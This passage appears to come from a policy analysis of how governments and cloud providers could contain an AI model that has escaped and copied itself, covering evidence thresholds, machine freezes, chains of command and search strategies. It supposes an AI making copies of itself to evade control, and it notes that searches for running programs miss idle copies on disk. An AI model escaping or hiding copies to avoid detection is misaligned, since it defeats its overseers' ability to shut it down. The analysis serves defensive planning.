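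The two government steps need different amounts of evidence because they cost different amounts. Suppose that freezing one customer's machines for three days costs $1 million if the alarm is false and averts a $10 billion loss if it is real. The freeze is then justified if the chance that the alarm is real is above 1 in 10,000, so one alarm should be enough. A search by every cloud company, with some unrelated services cut off, might cost $1 billion. That would require a chance above 10%, so officials would also need the second source. If they discover that the copy is already running, they should go straight to the stronger step.

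Freezing the machines is better than wiping them, because it preserves evidence for investigators and lets a wrongly suspected customer recover everything. The cloud company should cut the network connection before it contacts the account holder, because a running copy of the AI that receives a warning might make more copies.

A duty officer at one named agency should be able to order the freeze. The minister who decides on the stronger step needs a named deputy, which General Pliyev lacked in Cuba. The US government would first have to settle whether the NSA or the Commerce Department is in charge, which was unclear in June 2026. An export-control letter like the one it used then would not suit this plan well, because the plan needs a cloud company to switch off machines that may be in the same country as the developer. If the machines are abroad, the government has to ask another government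 to act, ideally under a procedure they have already agreed on.

Pausing the developer's training for a week would shorten a six-month lead over rivals by only about 4%. The developer could restart once it had found and closed the escape route and shown an outside inspector that the new controls stopped a replay of the escape. The government's orders could expire after 72 hours unless the minister renewed them in writing.

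The search for copies is harder to end. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a second copy exists, and that a search would find it 80% of the time. After one search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls to about 17%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing lowers it to about 4%. But if both searches look only for running programs, they will miss a copy sitting idle on a disk, and the second adds almost no information. The plan should let the developer restart before the search is over, and keep a smaller search going for months using a different method.
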